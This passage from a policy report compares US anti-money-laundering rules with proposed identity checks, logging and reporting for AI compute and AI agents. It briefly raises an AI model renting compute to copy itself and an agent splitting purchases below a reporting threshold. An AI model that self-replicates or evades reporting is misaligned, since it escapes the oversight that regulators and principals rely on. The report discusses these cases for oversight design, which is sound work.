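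The checks resemble those a bank makes on a company, but some go further. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, identify the directors, board members and every beneficial owner, and check the answers against government registries. It would ask what the compute was for, watch for use that did not fit that purpose, and keep records of whom it served or refused. It would also tell the government about customers who matched an official "high-risk" profile. The signs might include being on a US sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. The provider could check much of this profile just by comparing the customer with a list, which takes less judgement than filing a suspicious activity report.

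For more than a decade, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and many banks ignored them. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim conclude from this history that a regulator of compute should be willing to impose substantial fines for deliberate violations.

They also expect structuring, in which a developer divides a project among several accounts or cloud companies so that each part stays below the threshold. Providers would have to compare their customer lists to notice this. That could conflict with antitrust law, although cryptographic methods let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. Structuring should be harder with compute than with cash, because a large model trains more efficiently on one cluster of closely connected chips, whereas splitting a cash deposit takes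 only a little extra time.

Egan and Heim hoped that the federal database of company owners would help against shell companies, but the government has since largely abandoned it. They also suggested spot checks by government investigators, which still look workable because so few customers buy this much compute.

The scheme would miss most AI agents. Egan and Heim cover the compute used to train models but not the compute used to run them, so somebody who runs an agent on an existing model would not trigger a check. Structuring would also be much easier with agents, because a thousand separate agents do not need closely connected chips and their user could spread them over many accounts. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that an AI model might try to rent compute to copy itself, and say that providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. Heim, Fist and colleagues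 (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went further and argued that compute providers should have legal obligations related to AI deployment as well as development.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies that rent out servers and storage to identify their customers. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained the rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), and its reasons have more to do with hackers than with AI. Foreign hackers rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to new ones. Some used foreign resellers, who might not record their customers' identities. According to comments on an earlier notice, cloud providers had no standard questions for new customers and normally asked for an email address and a means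 of payment.

The rule would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* explains that providers would have had 30 days to drop a reseller they knew had not fixed its failings. Providers would also have had to report transactions that they knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in countries that many attackers used. It could also have exempted providers from the identity checks if they had a good programme against abuse.

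The rule concerned foreign customers, but Americans would have had to answer questions too. According to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a provider first had to determine whether a customer was foreign by examining the customer and all its beneficial owners. The law firm compares the proposal with AML rules because both require a "risk-based" programme that fits the company's size and products. It warns that the Commerce Department could find a programme inadequate even if it met every specific requirement. Before adjustment for inflation, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of 250,000 dollars or twice the value of the transaction. For wilful violations, Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer Other Requirements for IaaS Providers* lists up to 20 years in prison.

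i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal did not explain well enough what a risk-based programme required. It also argued that the definition of a provider ignored which companies actually had access to customer information. A wholesaler of server capacity may know only the reseller that pays it. The association wanted the department to promote voluntary programmes against abuse before imposing the rule.

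The department estimated that the rule would affect up to 1,837 providers and resellers and cost them up to 170 million dollars a year, DataBreachToday reported. At those upper limits, the average cost would be about 93,000 dollars a year, but the burden would be uneven. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* puts the number of core providers at about 25, so nearly all the affected companies would be resellers.

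The department has not finalised the rule, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online tracker of AI policy, lists it as not enacted. The rule rested on two presidential orders. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reports on AI training. The 2021 order behind the identity checks remains in force, and a White House notice of March 2026 lists it among the measures against foreign cyberattacks. The department could therefore still pursue the identity checks, but it would need another legal basis for the training reports.

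### The 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A newer rule covers the problem that Egan and Heim started from. It aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule in November, and it took effect on 19 November 2026.

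According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to certain companies, or on their behalf. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, unless the recipient is American-owned.

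To comply with the rule, a data centre has to know who its large customers are and who owns them. This is a narrow KYC duty. The operator needs to establish where the parent company is based, which is usually easier than identifying the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The rule does not include the general identity check proposed in 2024, so it changes little for a hacker who rents one ordinary server under a false name.

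### Checks at model companies

A model company is closer to an agent's user than a cloud company is, and can often see what the user asks the model to do. It can therefore offer different abilities to different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products based on the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

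A bank mainly needs to know who the customer is and whether its transactions make sense. Anthropic has to judge whether an applicant has a good reason to use a model that could help an attacker, which a passport can't establish. A security firm's staff can be who they claim to be and still misuse the model, or have their passwords stolen by someone who does.

OpenAI introduced a more conventional check in April 2025. Before an organisation can use some of the company's advanced models in its own software, someone must present a government identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. The check identifies a person connected with the organisation, but not necessarily its owners.

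Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not sell, such as China. Unlike the banks' 25 per cent test, this one does not involve identifying individual owners, so five Chinese companies with 20 per cent each would together exceed the limit if Anthropic adds up their shares.

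Companies set these conditions themselves and can change them at any time. There is no equivalent of bank examiners, so outsiders know much more about the stated conditions than about how strictly staff apply them.

### Wallets and models that nobody hosts

Checks by intermediaries miss people who don't use one. In finance, the clearest case is a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by its owner. Whoever holds the wallet's private key, a secret code, can spend the money in it. If an exchange keeps the key for a customer, the wallet is called "hosted". Exchanges operating in the United States must identify these customers and report suspicious activity. People who keep their own keys can pay one another directly. FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) warned that such payments "may never be scrutinized" under any AML programme.

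FinCEN proposed to collect information on transfers between customers of regulated firms and self-held wallets. For transfers above 3,000 dollars in either direction, the bank or exchange would have had to verify its customer's identity and record the other party's name and address. For transfers totalling more than 10,000 dollars within 24 hours, it would also have had to file a report. FinCEN modelled this report on the currency transaction report and would have extended the ban on structuring to it. Two people with self-held wallets could still have paid each other without any report.

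FinCEN had some evidence that criminals crossed this border. It had seen at least seventeen transactions above 10,000 dollars in 2017 and 2018 between American financial institutions and wallets linked to the Lazarus Group, hackers who steal for North Korea. The total amount of crime was much less certain. An industry estimate put illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2019 at 10 billion dollars, about 1 per cent of all cryptocurrency activity, while firms' suspicious activity reports that year covered 119 billion. The second figure is a poor measure of crime in 2019, because the reported activity was only suspected to be criminal and most of it had happened in earlier years.

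Much of the cryptocurrency industry opposed the proposal. Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* reported in August 2024 that the Treasury had withdrawn it, but the formal notice came only on 5 October 2026. FinCEN (2026) cited the comments it had received and the administration's deregulation programme. The same day, it dropped a proposal on "mixing", which combines different people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from.

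An agent that someone builds from a downloadable model and runs on private hardware falls into a similar gap, because it has no deployer. Chan and colleagues add that a user might build an agent from several companies' systems, none of which would seem important enough on its own to need visibility measures. They still expected deployers to cover a substantial share of agents, partly because the most capable models were available only through deployers, though that reason weakens as downloadable models improve.

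The comparison between wallets and agents is an inference, and the two differ in ways that affect enforcement. Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger under codes instead of names, and investigators can sometimes trace them to a person. No public ledger records what an agent does on a private computer, so investigators depend on traces left at the websites and services it used. A wallet's owner may also need an exchange to turn cryptocurrency into dollars, and the exchange will ask for identification. An agent that writes scam messages may never need a company that checks identities.

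A wallet needs almost no equipment, but running a capable model takes expensive chips, and running many agents takes many of them. Renting chips is often cheaper than buying them, so some people who run their own agents still rent from a cloud company.

### Resold access

A person can also buy access to a hosted model through someone else's account, without becoming the model company's customer. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Identity checks at model companies would have missed attackers who used either the open models or the resold access. The agency also said the attacks were not new in kind and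 that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

When access is resold, the model company may have checked the account holder's passport correctly and still not know who is giving the instructions. The 2024 cloud proposal was to make providers responsible for ordinary resellers' identity checks, but an illicit reseller will not cooperate. The company can still monitor the account, and if it finds abuse, it can close the account and give investigators the account holder's name. Identification is therefore useful mainly as a starting point for an investigation, unless the reseller opened the account with a stolen identity.

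### Reaching self-run agents through clouds and services

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to extend visibility to agents without a deployer. Compute providers could look for customers who run agents at scale and ask them to prove they have visibility measures. The services that agents need could also require identifiers or, for risky actions, proof that a human is involved.

The first method would focus on the users who could do the most damage, since running a hundred thousand agents takes a lot of rented compute. But the privacy protection in Egan and Heim's scheme limits what the provider can learn, because chip-hours measure how much a customer computes and not for what purpose. Training a model can be hard to distinguish from running one, and distinguishing agents from an ordinary chatbot would be harder still. The provider would have to rely on the customer's description of its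 business or look more closely at what the customer is running.

Chan and colleagues themselves warn that under the second option, compute providers that watch their customers may learn sensitive things about the people those customers serve, and may not keep the information secure. Because a few companies dominate the market, monitoring all their users would mean monitoring much of society. A bank's files cover a customer's money, but a cloud company might host the same person's medical records, messages and work. These risks are a strong reason to limit the provider's role to identifying very large customers and asking them questions, even though some will lie.

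Checks by services can be narrower. A laboratory supplier could ask who is ordering a dangerous pathogen without knowing anything else about the customer's agent, and the check would work whether the agent ran in the cloud or on a private computer. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing such services, and business uses over personal ones. The method works only when the agent needs the service's consent, so a company could not demand an identifier from a hacker's agent that was attacking it.

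If most useful services accepted agents only from certified deployers, people would also come under pressure to use those deployers, even ones that kept excessive logs or worked badly in their language. Chan and colleagues propose making identifiers easy to get for people who run their own agents. They point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. Such a certificate shows that a browser has reached the right web address, but not who owns the site or whether the owner is honest. A free agent identifier would have the same limit unless its issuer checked passports, which would bring back much of the cost and loss of privacy that the free identifier was meant to avoid.

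## Which records are reported, kept for later or passed along

Once a company knows whose agent it is dealing with, it needs to know what to do with the record of the agent's activity. Under American rules, banks have for decades handled records in three ways. They send some to the government automatically, keep others and search them when an investigator asks, and, for certain payments, pass the customer's identity on to the next bank. Companies could handle agent logs in any of these ways, though Chan and colleagues would leave most agent records with deployers.

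### Half a century of the 10,000-dollar report

The Treasury set the threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs) at 10,000 dollars in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) estimates that this would be about 72,880 dollars in 2023 money. Reports meant for very large sums of cash now cover a busy restaurant's takings from a good weekend. Filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably explains part of the increase, but software also finds related deposits that tellers would miss.

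GAO studied what happened to these reports after banks filed them. Using FinCEN's data on the roughly 167 million CTRs from fiscal years 2014 to 2023, it checked which ones law enforcement agencies had accessed through FinCEN's search portal. It also obtained data from five agencies' internal systems, surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access (197 replied), and interviewed investigators, privacy groups, and 13 banks and credit unions.

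Agencies had accessed about 5.4 per cent of the reports through the portal. The newest reports had been available for only a short time, but even among reports from fiscal year 2014, agencies had accessed only 7.6 per cent by the end of 2023. The portal figure also omits searches in agencies' own systems. When GAO combined the two, it found that agencies accessed about 4 million of the 167 million reports in 2023, or less than 3 per cent.

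Access is a rough measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. The data also do not record when an investigator reads only the part of a report shown on the portal's results page. The 95 per cent of reports that were not accessed may still have value, since a bank cannot tell in advance which customer an investigator will look up, but most of them describe lawful business by people whom no investigator ever looked up.

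GAO estimated from its survey that 96 per cent of the agencies had used currency transaction reports (CTRs) between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91 per cent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90 per cent could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead, and 64 per cent could have done so about as efficiently.

### What a higher threshold would lose

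If the threshold had kept up with inflation, banks and other firms would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer CTRs in every year since 2014. GAO calculated that even a threshold of 20,000 dollars would have removed 65 per cent of the reports filed in 2023, because so many describe sums just above the current threshold. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, for example by raising the threshold or exempting more customers, and FinCEN agreed.

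Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, told GAO that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work. In support, the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) reports that two thirds of the investigations they opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject with at least one CTR. The median amounts were close to the threshold, at 12,000 dollars for cash paid in and 12,543 for cash taken out. In 67 or 74 per cent of investigations based solely on a CTR, depending on the period, the main subject had an "aggregated" report (one that combines several transactions on the same day) below 20,000 dollars.

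These figures show how often a smaller report existed, but not how often a case depended on it. The same person may also have had larger CTRs or a SAR, and anyone who runs a cash business is likely to have some CTRs. Few cases start from CTRs. According to the IRS, 11.7 per cent of investigations opened in fiscal 2025 originated from a Bank Secrecy Act report, and 9.2 per cent of those came from a CTR, or about one investigation in a hundred overall. More often, a CTR adds a detail to an open case, such as the name of the employee who brought in a company's cash, which the bank's ordinary records may not include.

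A threshold of 20,000 dollars would therefore hinder investigators somewhat, but probably much less than the IRS's percentages suggest at first sight. In GAO's survey, 76 per cent of agencies expected a higher threshold to make fighting crime harder, and 52 per cent thought a lower one would help. But agencies do not pay banks for the reports, so they have little reason to give any up.

Raising the threshold is also an imprecise way to remove unused reports. In 2023 agencies accessed 3.4 per cent of reports on sums above 50,000 dollars, not much more than the 2.2 per cent they accessed of those on smaller sums. The type of firm that filed the report mattered more. Agencies accessed 9.8 per cent of recent reports from money services businesses, which cash cheques and send or exchange money outside the banks, but only 2.7 per cent of those from banks and similar institutions.

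### Exemptions that banks rarely use

Exemptions could remove reports on customers who are unlikely to launder money. Food shops, restaurants and petrol stations appear in more CTRs than any other known type of business, and agencies look at reports on these businesses less often than average. Officials from the IRS, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations told GAO they would support exempting more low-risk cash businesses.

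The existing exemptions achieve less than Congress hoped. Listed companies qualify easily, but the two main American exchanges list only about 6,000, while CTRs named nearly 11 million business customers in 2023. To exempt a company that is not listed, a bank has to establish that no more than half of the company's revenue comes from excluded activities such as gambling, car sales or sending money, and then check every year that it still qualifies. A petrol station that also sells lottery tickets and money transfers takes some work to assess. Large and regional banks generally told GAO that filing the reports was cheaper and safer.

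Deployers would face the same choice. Suppose a rule required reports on large purchases by agents but exempted established businesses with a clean record. A deployer's software could produce the report at almost no cost, while checking whether a business qualified would take staff time and risk mistakes, so most deployers would report every large purchase. An exemption works only if it is easier to use than the report it replaces, so a regulator might have to publish a list of exempt businesses.

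### A national threshold that has not moved

Congress told the Treasury to review the CTR threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury had still not reported its findings by July 2024. In October 2025 nine senators introduced a bill to raise the threshold to 30,000 dollars and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September 2026 that the department might raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The national threshold was still 10,000 dollars that autumn.

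FinCEN has lowered the threshold for reporting cash transactions near the Mexican border. It did so through a "geographic targeting order", which lets it impose extra duties on certain businesses in certain places for a limited time. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to report cash transactions of as little as $200. When that order expired in September 2025, FinCEN replaced it with one that set the threshold at $1,000 and covered a larger area, according to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN’s reporting order for businesses* (2026).

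The geographic targeting order that FinCEN reissued on 2 September 2026 covers cash transactions between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars at money services businesses in parts of five counties in Texas and three in New Mexico. FinCEN wants the reports to give investigators leads on drug cartels. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) explains that businesses must also verify the identity of people who make certain transactions and keep the records. The order runs until 1 March 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that this version dropped California and Arizona and replaced whole counties in the other two states with particular ZIP codes.

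Businesses challenged the 200-dollar order in court. In July 2026 a divided federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction that protects money services businesses in southern California. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Defer FinCEN Cartel Focus* (2026), the majority found that the business that sued was likely to suffer lasting harm from the paperwork and from losing customers who did not want to appear in a report. McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* explains that FinCEN could not impose such a broad duty through a targeting order without first seeking public comment. The law firm thinks this reasoning casts doubt on the later orders too. In Texas, the court in *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses* found the 200-dollar threshold likely arbitrary and faulted FinCEN for ignoring how the cartels might respond.

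FinCEN had reason to single out money services businesses, since investigators look at their reports more often than at banks' reports. But a $200 threshold also triggers reports on people cashing a week's wages, and a cartel can avoid it by sending couriers to a shop in the next postal district. A regulator of AI agents could similarly set a lower threshold for one kind of purchase, such as laboratory supplies, than for others. It would need evidence that the extra reports were useful and a plan for buyers moving elsewhere.

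### Staying under the line

People who know a reporting threshold can keep their transactions under it. American law makes this a crime, called structuring, only when the person's purpose is to evade a report, so a shopkeeper who deposits 9,000 dollars every evening because that is what the shop earns has done nothing wrong. Banks mentioned structuring on SARs more than 900,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Investigators value the CTR partly because criminals who want to avoid it have to behave oddly, which gets them noticed.

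Asking for personal details on large transactions can also make innocent customers look suspicious. Bank staff told the US Government Accountability Office that some customers cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones because they are uncomfortable giving those details. The bank may then have to file a suspicious activity report, which contains the same details and an account of why the customer looked suspicious.

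In 1987, the Treasury began requiring banks to add up a person's cash transactions for the day, to limit evasion. Although banks report only large sums under this rule, they may need to identify people who make small transactions in case a later one takes the day's total over the reporting threshold. GAO found that banks interpret the rule differently. Some record the identity of everyone who handles cash at the counter, at least one starts at 500 dollars, and three large banks collect no identity information below 10,000 dollars.

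Reports that name many parties can be hard to use. One large bank described a currency transaction report (CTR) with more than 750 parties. Investigators told GAO that such reports can lump together unrelated transactions, making it hard to trace the money. They also turn up in more searches because they contain more names. In 2023, agencies accessed 52 per cent of the reports with more than fifty parties, compared with 2.3 per cent of all reports, but many of the larger reports may have come up through chance matches.

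### Ten agents with 950 dollars each

Adding up transactions is harder when AI agents make them. Suppose a rule requires a report whenever an agent's purchases exceed 1,000 dollars in a day, and one principal uses ten agents that each spend 950 dollars that day. The principal has spent 9,500 dollars, but this may go unreported unless someone adds up the purchases of all ten agents.

| How the purchases are added up | Largest total that anyone sees | Report? |
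|---|---|---|
| Each purchase on its own | 950 dollars | No |
| All of one agent's purchases | 950 dollars | No |
| By principal at each shop, if the agents use ten different shops | 950 dollars | No |
| By principal at each deployer, if ten deployers run one agent each | 950 dollars | No |
| By principal at one deployer that runs all ten agents | 9,500 dollars | Yes |
| By principal across all deployers, or at a card company that pays for everything | 9,500 dollars | Yes |

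The 9,500 dollars becomes visible only if someone can see all ten purchases and link them to the same principal. An identifier for each agent is not enough, even if every shop checks it. If nobody links the records, a principal with *n* agents can spend almost *n* × 1,000 dollars a day without a report, so a hundred agents could spend 95,000 dollars at 950 each. A launderer who splits up cash has to find and pay couriers, but somebody who already has one agent can start another in seconds.

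A central office would not solve this by itself. If ten deployers report only totals above the threshold, the office receives nothing about this principal. If the principal instead had two agents at each of five deployers, the office would receive five reports of 1,900 dollars and could add them up. To catch the case with ten deployers, it would need records of purchases below the threshold, including those of nearly everyone who shops through an agent. Banks have the same gap, because a person who deposits 9,500 dollars at each of ten banks does not trigger a CTR at any of them.

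Linking also depends on the identity checks behind the credentials, because a principal who registers the agents under ten company names will look like ten customers who spent 950 dollars each.

The legal test for structuring would be awkward to apply to agents. A company might give an agent to each of its ten departments because they buy different things. An agent might also split an order without being told to, for instance because it has learned to finish tasks quickly and purchases under 1,000 dollars go through without delay. A prosecutor would have to prove that the principal wanted to evade the report, and the principal's instructions might not mention reports. It would be simpler to add up each principal's purchases, whatever the reason for the split, and use the intent test only for punishment. But this would also produce reports on the ten-department company and many others like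 it.

### Searching the bank's own files

A bank can also keep its records and search them when the government supplies a name, as under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act. An investigator looking for a suspect's accounts no longer has to guess which of several thousand banks to ask.

1. A law enforcement agency sends FinCEN the names of its suspects, with identifying details such as dates of birth. It has to certify that it reasonably suspects each of them of money laundering or terrorism on the basis of credible evidence.
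2. FinCEN reviews the request and puts the names on a list, which it normally sends to financial institutions every two weeks through a secure website.
3. Each institution looks for accounts that the suspects hold now or held in the past twelve months. It also searches the past six months for fund transfers and for transactions by people without an account.
4. The institution has 14 days to tell FinCEN about any match. If it finds nothing, it does not reply.
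5. FinCEN tells the investigator which institutions have a match. To see the account records themselves, the investigator needs a subpoena or another legal order.

The government therefore learns where a suspect banks, but nothing about the other customers whose files the banks searched. Banks are not allowed to tell the suspect about the request. They can use the list to decide whether to open or keep an account, but a match does not require them to close one.

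GAO asked agencies whether they could have used section 314(a) requests if CTRs had not been available. An estimated 66 per cent said yes, but only 25 per cent thought the requests would have been about as efficient. This is a much poorer result than for SARs, because a search of FinCEN's database takes moments and can concern any kind of crime, while a section 314(a) request can take weeks, covers only suspected laundering and terrorism, and cannot begin until the investigator has a name.

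The system also exposes the names of people who may be innocent to thousands of institutions, which a central database does not do. If a bank closes such a person's account as a precaution, it cannot explain why.

The closest equivalent for AI agents would be a search of deployers' activity logs. A regulator that suspected an agent of running a scam would send the agent's identifier, or the principal's name, to every deployer and ask for matches within a set time. An identifier could work better than a human name because each agent can have a unique one. The regulator could then seek a court order for the logs of the few deployers that reported a match. This would largely remove the difficulty of asking twenty deployers one by one, without putting all their logs in one place.

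This works only if the logs exist, and Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may choose not to store an agent's inputs, to protect users' privacy. A deployer that deletes everything after 30 days could answer a question about last week but not one about last year. It could instead keep a small index of which principals used which agents and when, and delete the conversations sooner. An investigator could then use the index to check for a match, though the details might be gone.

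Fourteen days may also be too long. A suspect's bank account will probably still exist in two weeks, but an agent can finish its work and shut down within an hour. For urgent cases, software could search the index as soon as a request arrived. But searches that take seconds make it easy to make too many requests, so the requirement to certify a suspicion beforehand would matter more. A regulator might also want to search for a pattern, such as all principals whose agents bought a certain chemical. Section 314(a) does not allow this, since each request has to name a suspect. A search by pattern looks through everyone's activity to find suspects, so it needs stricter limits than a search for one agent.

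### Identity that travels with a payment

The American "travel rule" requires information about the sender to accompany transfers of 3,000 dollars or more. The sender's bank must pass on the sender's name, address and account number, the amount, the date and the recipient's bank, along with any details it has about the recipient. Each bank that later forwards the payment passes this information on too. These banks can then check the sender against a sanctions list, and an investigator who finds the payment anywhere along the route can see where it started.

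In 2020 FinCEN proposed lowering this threshold to 250 dollars for transfers that begin or end outside the United States. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed the same cut for the separate rule on which transfer records banks must keep. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that the agencies withdrew the plan on 9 November 2026, so both thresholds remain at 3,000 dollars.

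The agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters expected the lower threshold to burden small institutions and make it harder for migrants to send money home. These customers might then turn to channels with less oversight, leaving the authorities with less information than before. Others argued for raising the threshold, because the 3,000-dollar limit dates from 1995. The agencies gave different reasons for dropping the plan: the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and law. Their decision is therefore weak evidence that the objections were right.

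International standards have become stricter over the same period. In June 2025 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) revised its payments standard. When an individual sends more than 1,000 dollars or euros to an individual in another country, the sender's name, address and date of birth should accompany the money. The revision also clarifies which firm in a payment chain is responsible for that information. Firms should also use tools against fraud and error, such as checking that the recipient's name matches the account. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the revised standard. The American threshold is three times as high as FATF's, so the United States will have to lower it or accept criticism at its next review.

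For AI agents, the counterpart is a credential sent with each request, like the one Larch Trading's purchasing agent showed the wholesaler. The wholesaler can use it to refuse an order before anything goes wrong. A later report or a search of old logs would come too late for that.

Chains of agents make this harder. Larch's agent might ask a second company's agent to find a supplier, and that agent might hire a third to arrange delivery. If the second company replaces Larch's name on the request with its own, the delivery firm cannot tell whose goods it is carrying. FATF's attempt to settle who is responsible for the information in a payment chain would be useful here too. A rule could require every deployer to pass on the original principal's identifier unchanged and add its own.

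An agent's credential need not include the principal's name. Some website sign-in systems already give each site a different code for the same person, so that two sites cannot combine their records on that person. Agent credentials could do the same, with the deployer or an independent body holding the key that links the codes. If ten agents each spent 950 dollars at a different shop for the same principal, each shop would see a valid code and its own sale, and only the holder of the key could add up the 9,500 dollars. Banks need the actual name to check it against sanctions lists, but a shop that sells printer paper does not, as long as somebody it trusts has made that check.

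### Choosing a design for agent logs

Automatic reports would give the government far more data than the other two designs. If a million principals used one deployer's agents every day, and the purchases of 2 per cent of them exceeded the threshold, the deployer would file 20,000 reports a day, or 7.3 million a year. That is more than a third of the CTRs that American firms filed in 2023. If the government relied on searches, it would receive only the matches, though deployers would still have to store the records. Travelling identifiers add only a few lines to each request, but every company along the way may keep a copy.

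The designs also help with different tasks. A central database is best for an investigator who wants to see activity at several companies at once or does not yet know which ones to ask. A search is enough for an investigator who already has an identifier, and a credential helps a shop that must decide immediately whether to accept an order. None of them helps much with harm spread thinly over many decisions. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens, interviews and hires job applicants for a company over a long period. Its bias might be apparent only in figures from many companies, and no single decision would cross a threshold or give an investigator a reason to search. Regular statistics on such agents' decisions would be more useful than any of the three designs.

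Privacy is the main argument against automatic reports. Most of the think tanks and privacy groups that GAO interviewed opposed collecting personal information for currency transaction reports, and two feared that records of lawful transactions would become a vast surveillance database. If deployers search their own records instead, an agent's log stays with the deployer unless a court orders its release. An identifier that travels with the agent reveals little to the government but can reveal a lot to businesses, especially if it contains a real name.

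For most agent activity, the best combination seems to be logs that stay with the deployer, a search system like section 314(a), and credentials that carry codes instead of names. Automatic reports would suit only a few kinds of event that are rare and serious enough for an official to review each one. An agent's purchase of dangerous laboratory material might qualify, but a 1,000-dollar purchase would not qualify on its amount alone. This judgement rests on the financial rules, since nobody has compared the designs on real agent logs.

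If a regulator does choose a threshold, GAO's study suggests how to avoid the CTR's problems. The threshold should rise with inflation, or with typical spending by agents, so that ordinary purchases don't gradually cross it. The regulator should also measure how often investigators use the reports and act on the results. FinCEN collects data on access to the reports but, according to GAO, does not use them to evaluate the reporting requirement, and it had no performance goals for CTRs.

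Reports should also be short. The CTR form has 57 fields. An estimated 60 per cent of agencies rarely or never used the customer's gender, and 75 per cent rarely or never used the industry code, but 94 per cent used the account number at least occasionally. A report on an agent probably needs only the agent's and the principal's identifiers, the other party, the amount, the time and the type of purchase. If investigators needed the instructions behind the purchase, they could request them from the deployer.

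Finally, reports on agents should expire. Until June 2024, FinCEN's policy was to keep CTRs available to investigators indefinitely. In 2023, agencies accessed about four times as many reports from 2022 as from 2014. The older reports were therefore much less useful, but they still exposed the people named in them. A regulator could, for instance, delete reports on agents after five years unless an investigator had asked to keep them for an open case.

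## Automated monitoring and false alarms

Searches of stored records start from a known suspect. To find wrongdoing that nobody yet suspects, a bank or a deployer has to monitor all its customers. Banks have long used monitoring software, and most of its alerts lead to nothing.

### From a rule to a report

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) divides suspicious activity reporting into six stages. A bank maintains a monitoring system, reviews the alerts, turns some of them into cases, and decides whether each case is suspicious. It then records its reasons for not reporting some cases and files suspicious activity reports (SARs) on the others.

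Suppose a bank's software raises an alert when an account receives three or more cash deposits of between 8,000 and 10,000 dollars within ten days. The rule is meant to detect structuring, since deposits of this size fall just under the reporting threshold. The software receives the day's transactions in a batch every night, so it checks them only after the money has moved. One week the restaurant from the earlier example deposits 8,400, 9,100 and 8,800 dollars, and the third deposit triggers an alert.

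*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), which draws partly on 63 interviews with people in compliance, technology and law enforcement, describes three levels of review at large banks. At the first level, a junior employee, often in another country, looks for an obvious innocent explanation for the alert. If a restaurant has banked similar sums every week since it opened, the employee will probably close the alert. If its takings have suddenly doubled, the alert goes to a second-level investigator, who may ask the restaurant or another bank for information. Third-level staff, who often come from the police, the military or intelligence, can use more sources and recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). EY (2018) surveyed compliance leaders, mainly about their European operations, and found that 67 per cent of investigators worked on initial reviews and 22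 per cent on more detailed ones.

The numbers in the rule are a compromise. If the lower limit were 5,000 dollars, the bank would flag more people who structure their deposits, but also many more restaurants. Banks choose a setting by trying different values and having staff review a sample of the alerts on either side of it. If lowering the limit from 8,000 to 7,000 dollars adds no alerts that look suspicious, the bank can leave it at 8,000.

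This test depends on whether staff can recognise laundering, and the authorities tell them little about what it looks like. One specialist told Redhead that choosing the settings felt like "a shot in the dark". A bank also cannot choose settings to match the number of alerts its staff can handle, because FinCEN has fined banks for capping alerts in this way.

### What large banks reported for 2017

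*Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, covers 19 of the institute's members, with assets ranging from about 50 billion to over 500 billion dollars. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). Among the banks that recorded when law enforcement contacted them about a SAR, the median share of SARs that led to such contact was 4 per cent.

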